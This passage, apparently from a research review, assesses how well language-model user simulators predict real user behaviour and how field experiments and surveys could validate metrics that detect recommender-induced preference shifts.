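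A high correlation here would not necessarily mean that the simulator can pick the better strategy. The papers don't specify whether the outcomes they correlated across the 55 tests were page counts or differences between strategies. If they were page counts from two strategies per test, and these counts varied more between tests than within them, a simulator could pick the wrong winner in all 55 tests and still have a correlation above 0.999. The share of tests in which it picked the right winner would be more informative.

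The number of pages visited is also ambiguous, since people who can't find anything they want to eat may visit more. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check any of this. The second result also isn't an independent replication of the first.

Bougie and colleagues also used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender that they then deployed. Average satisfaction was 4.24 with these settings, compared with 3.86 for settings chosen by nDCG and 3.82 for the original settings. This test is closer to the intended use of a simulator than a correlation is, but it has no error bars, and its description omits how the platform measured satisfaction.

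Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that continuous feeds may require simulated users whose preferences evolve, especially when the simulator is used to optimise policies that influence people over time. A safe-shift metric is needed in exactly those cases, and 55 correct forecasts of page counts would provide little evidence about them.

### The same tasks with people and with language models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much easier simulated customers are to serve than real people. They used τ-bench, which is related to and predates the customer-service benchmark in the *LOGIGEN* experiment. In 165 airline and retail tasks, 451 paid participants and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent for both groups.

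The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models inflated its success rate. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or simulate users lowered it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to their difficulty in following instructions for complex roles.

The simulated customers tended to be polite and to volunteer information. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier needed eight turns because they gave details only when asked, while GPT-4o needed three.

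To compare satisfaction, people and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale's range, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The experiment also gives some evidence about metric error. Success on τ-bench depends on an automatic check of the final database, so the rise from 63.6% to 77.8% is model error, because only the users changed. But the check's results were barely related to participants' own judgments. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

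Neither the customers' judgments nor the database check is clearly the right standard. Customers can't see the database and may not notice a wrong booking, and an agent that correctly refuses a refund can pass the database check while leaving the customer without what they wanted. The participants were also playing the role of customers and had no real purifier to return.

Making a simulator more realistic in some respects can make its predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their data, by hesitating more and revealing information gradually. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The average error in success rates, across tasks grouped by difficulty, grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

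People interacted with only one agent, so the experiment can't show whether the inflation would cancel out when simulated customers compare several agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a representative subset of the tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds.

Realism on one kind of task is also a poor guide to realism on another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users seeking help with coding or writing. It grouped conversations by how the user behaved and measured how much the mix of behaviours differed, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding, two samples of real users differed from each other by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246.

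The model HumanLM-opinion was practically tied for best on coding, at 0.247, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiment it scored 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Mehri and colleagues also found that most simulators behave alike, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they simulate people accurately.

### Good rankings from an unrealistic user

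A simulator can behave unrealistically and still rank systems well. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) simulated people who search for information by conversation. They built twelve search systems and had a language model rate the top five passages from each. They compared the resulting ranking of the systems with one based on relevance judgements by human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute.

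Kendall's τ was 0.66 on questions from 2023 and 0.91 on those from 2024 and 2025. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.91 means about 63 were in the right order. The simulated searcher was still easy to tell from a real one. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as theirs.

These results are compatible because the systems in the ranking test searched with queries based on real users' questions, not the simulated searcher's queries. The language model only judged whether the passages were relevant, which doesn't require writing like a user. The NIST assessors weren't the original users either. Removing the simulated user's personal background from the instructions made little difference to the agreement, which fits this explanation.

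The twelve systems also varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank correctly. Among the six closest in quality, τ was 0.87 in 2024 but only 0.33 in 2023, a value that could easily be due to chance.

The unrealistic behaviour can distort measured retrieval quality when the simulated searcher writes the queries. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, on turns where real users' queries had retrieved little, the prompted simulator overestimated retrieval quality by 0.136 nDCG, on a scale from 0 to 1. It found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users found none. Telling it to write briefly reduced the overestimate to 0.087. Fine-tuning a model on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

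Part of the 0.136 could come from how they chose the turns. If one person's query happens to fail, another person's will often do better, so even a perfectly realistic simulator might seem too successful on these turns. But the fine-tuned simulator was tested on the same turns and showed hardly any bias, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the 0.136. Having a second group of people write queries for the same turns would settle the question.

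Testing a recommender with a safe-shift metric requires a simulator that can estimate how well items suit a set of preferences and predict what people will choose and how they will change. Accuracy at rating passages is evidence only of the first ability, and only when the need is stated in advance.

### What behaviour cannot confirm

The 2022 experiment used its oracle for several purposes, and real people can serve only some of them.

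| What the oracle supplied | What a live experiment can supply |
|---|---|
| Choices under a new policy | The same, for the people assigned to that policy |
| Choices under random slates | The same, for a group that sees random slates |
| A user's preferences | Only an inference from choices, through a choice model |
| The same user's preferences under another policy | Nothing for an individual; at best a comparison of group averages, which needs the same inference |

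Most validation experiments would benefit from including the group with random slates. A platform could then check whether its user model correctly predicts what people in that group choose. This would test part of the forecast of natural preferences, which was the learned model's weakest output.

Forecasting viewing more accurately may not show that a user model is right about preferences themselves. Suppose people assigned to a new policy start watching many more crime dramas. One user model could represent this as a new taste for crime, and another as a new habit of opening the first thing on the screen, which is usually a crime drama, with no change in taste. The two models can predict the same viewing under every policy the platform has tried, but a safe-shift metric would report a large shift with the first model and none with the second.

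The platform can narrow the possibilities with further experiments, such as moving the crime dramas down the screen to see whether people look for them. If people scroll past other programmes to find one, the habit explanation becomes less likely. But each experiment rules out only the models that predicted a different result, and a platform cannot list all the models that remain.

It is even harder to use people's behaviour to check whether the metric correctly identifies harmful changes. Even if everyone agreed that people had acquired a taste for crime drama, their viewing wouldn't show whether the change was bad for them. Live behaviour can reduce the part of the model error that shows up in choices, but not the metric error.

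### Adding questions to a live experiment

A field experiment could also ask people about their attitudes and wellbeing. The platform would randomly assign each user to one of two recommenders and give everyone the same survey before and after. The difference between the groups' average answers at the end would estimate the recommender's effect on what people say they want or believe, without relying on a choice model.

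This would provide a test that click data can't. If a user model predicts that one policy will increase people's interest in politics by a certain amount, researchers could compare that prediction with the difference in reported interest. A model that predicts clicks well but gets this difference badly wrong should not be trusted to compute a safe-shift metric, unless there is reason to doubt the survey.

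Survey answers depend on wording, as Kanwal and Tran's review found. Random assignment removes much of this problem, because a question that inflates everyone's answers equally doesn't change the difference between groups. But random assignment doesn't help if the recommender changes how people interpret the question. Someone who has spent a month reading partisan news might call themselves "moderately interested" in politics because the people they now read are much more interested.

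The platform would also need a lot of participants. If interest in politics has a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance level. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces this to about 3,200 per group. People who find a recommender unpleasant may stop using it and ignore the second survey, so researchers should follow up with those who leave.

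Questions about attitudes can show that people have changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Asking people whether they are glad they changed would give some evidence about their meta-preferences, though the recommender may have changed those too. Wellbeing questions can also miss harm, since a person drawn into conspiracy theories may report being content.

Researchers could avoid part of this problem by asking both groups before the experiment how they would like their tastes to develop, because neither recommender would have influenced the answers yet. If someone said they wanted to read more about science and less about celebrities, a metric that flagged their shift towards science would be giving a false alarm. These answers aren't final either, since people can be glad of changes they never asked for, and the incumbent recommender may already have influenced what they want.

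A platform could reduce the ethical problem with testing manipulation on real people by comparing its existing recommender with a penalised one. It would then never deliberately give anyone a policy that it expects to be more manipulative than the one they already use.
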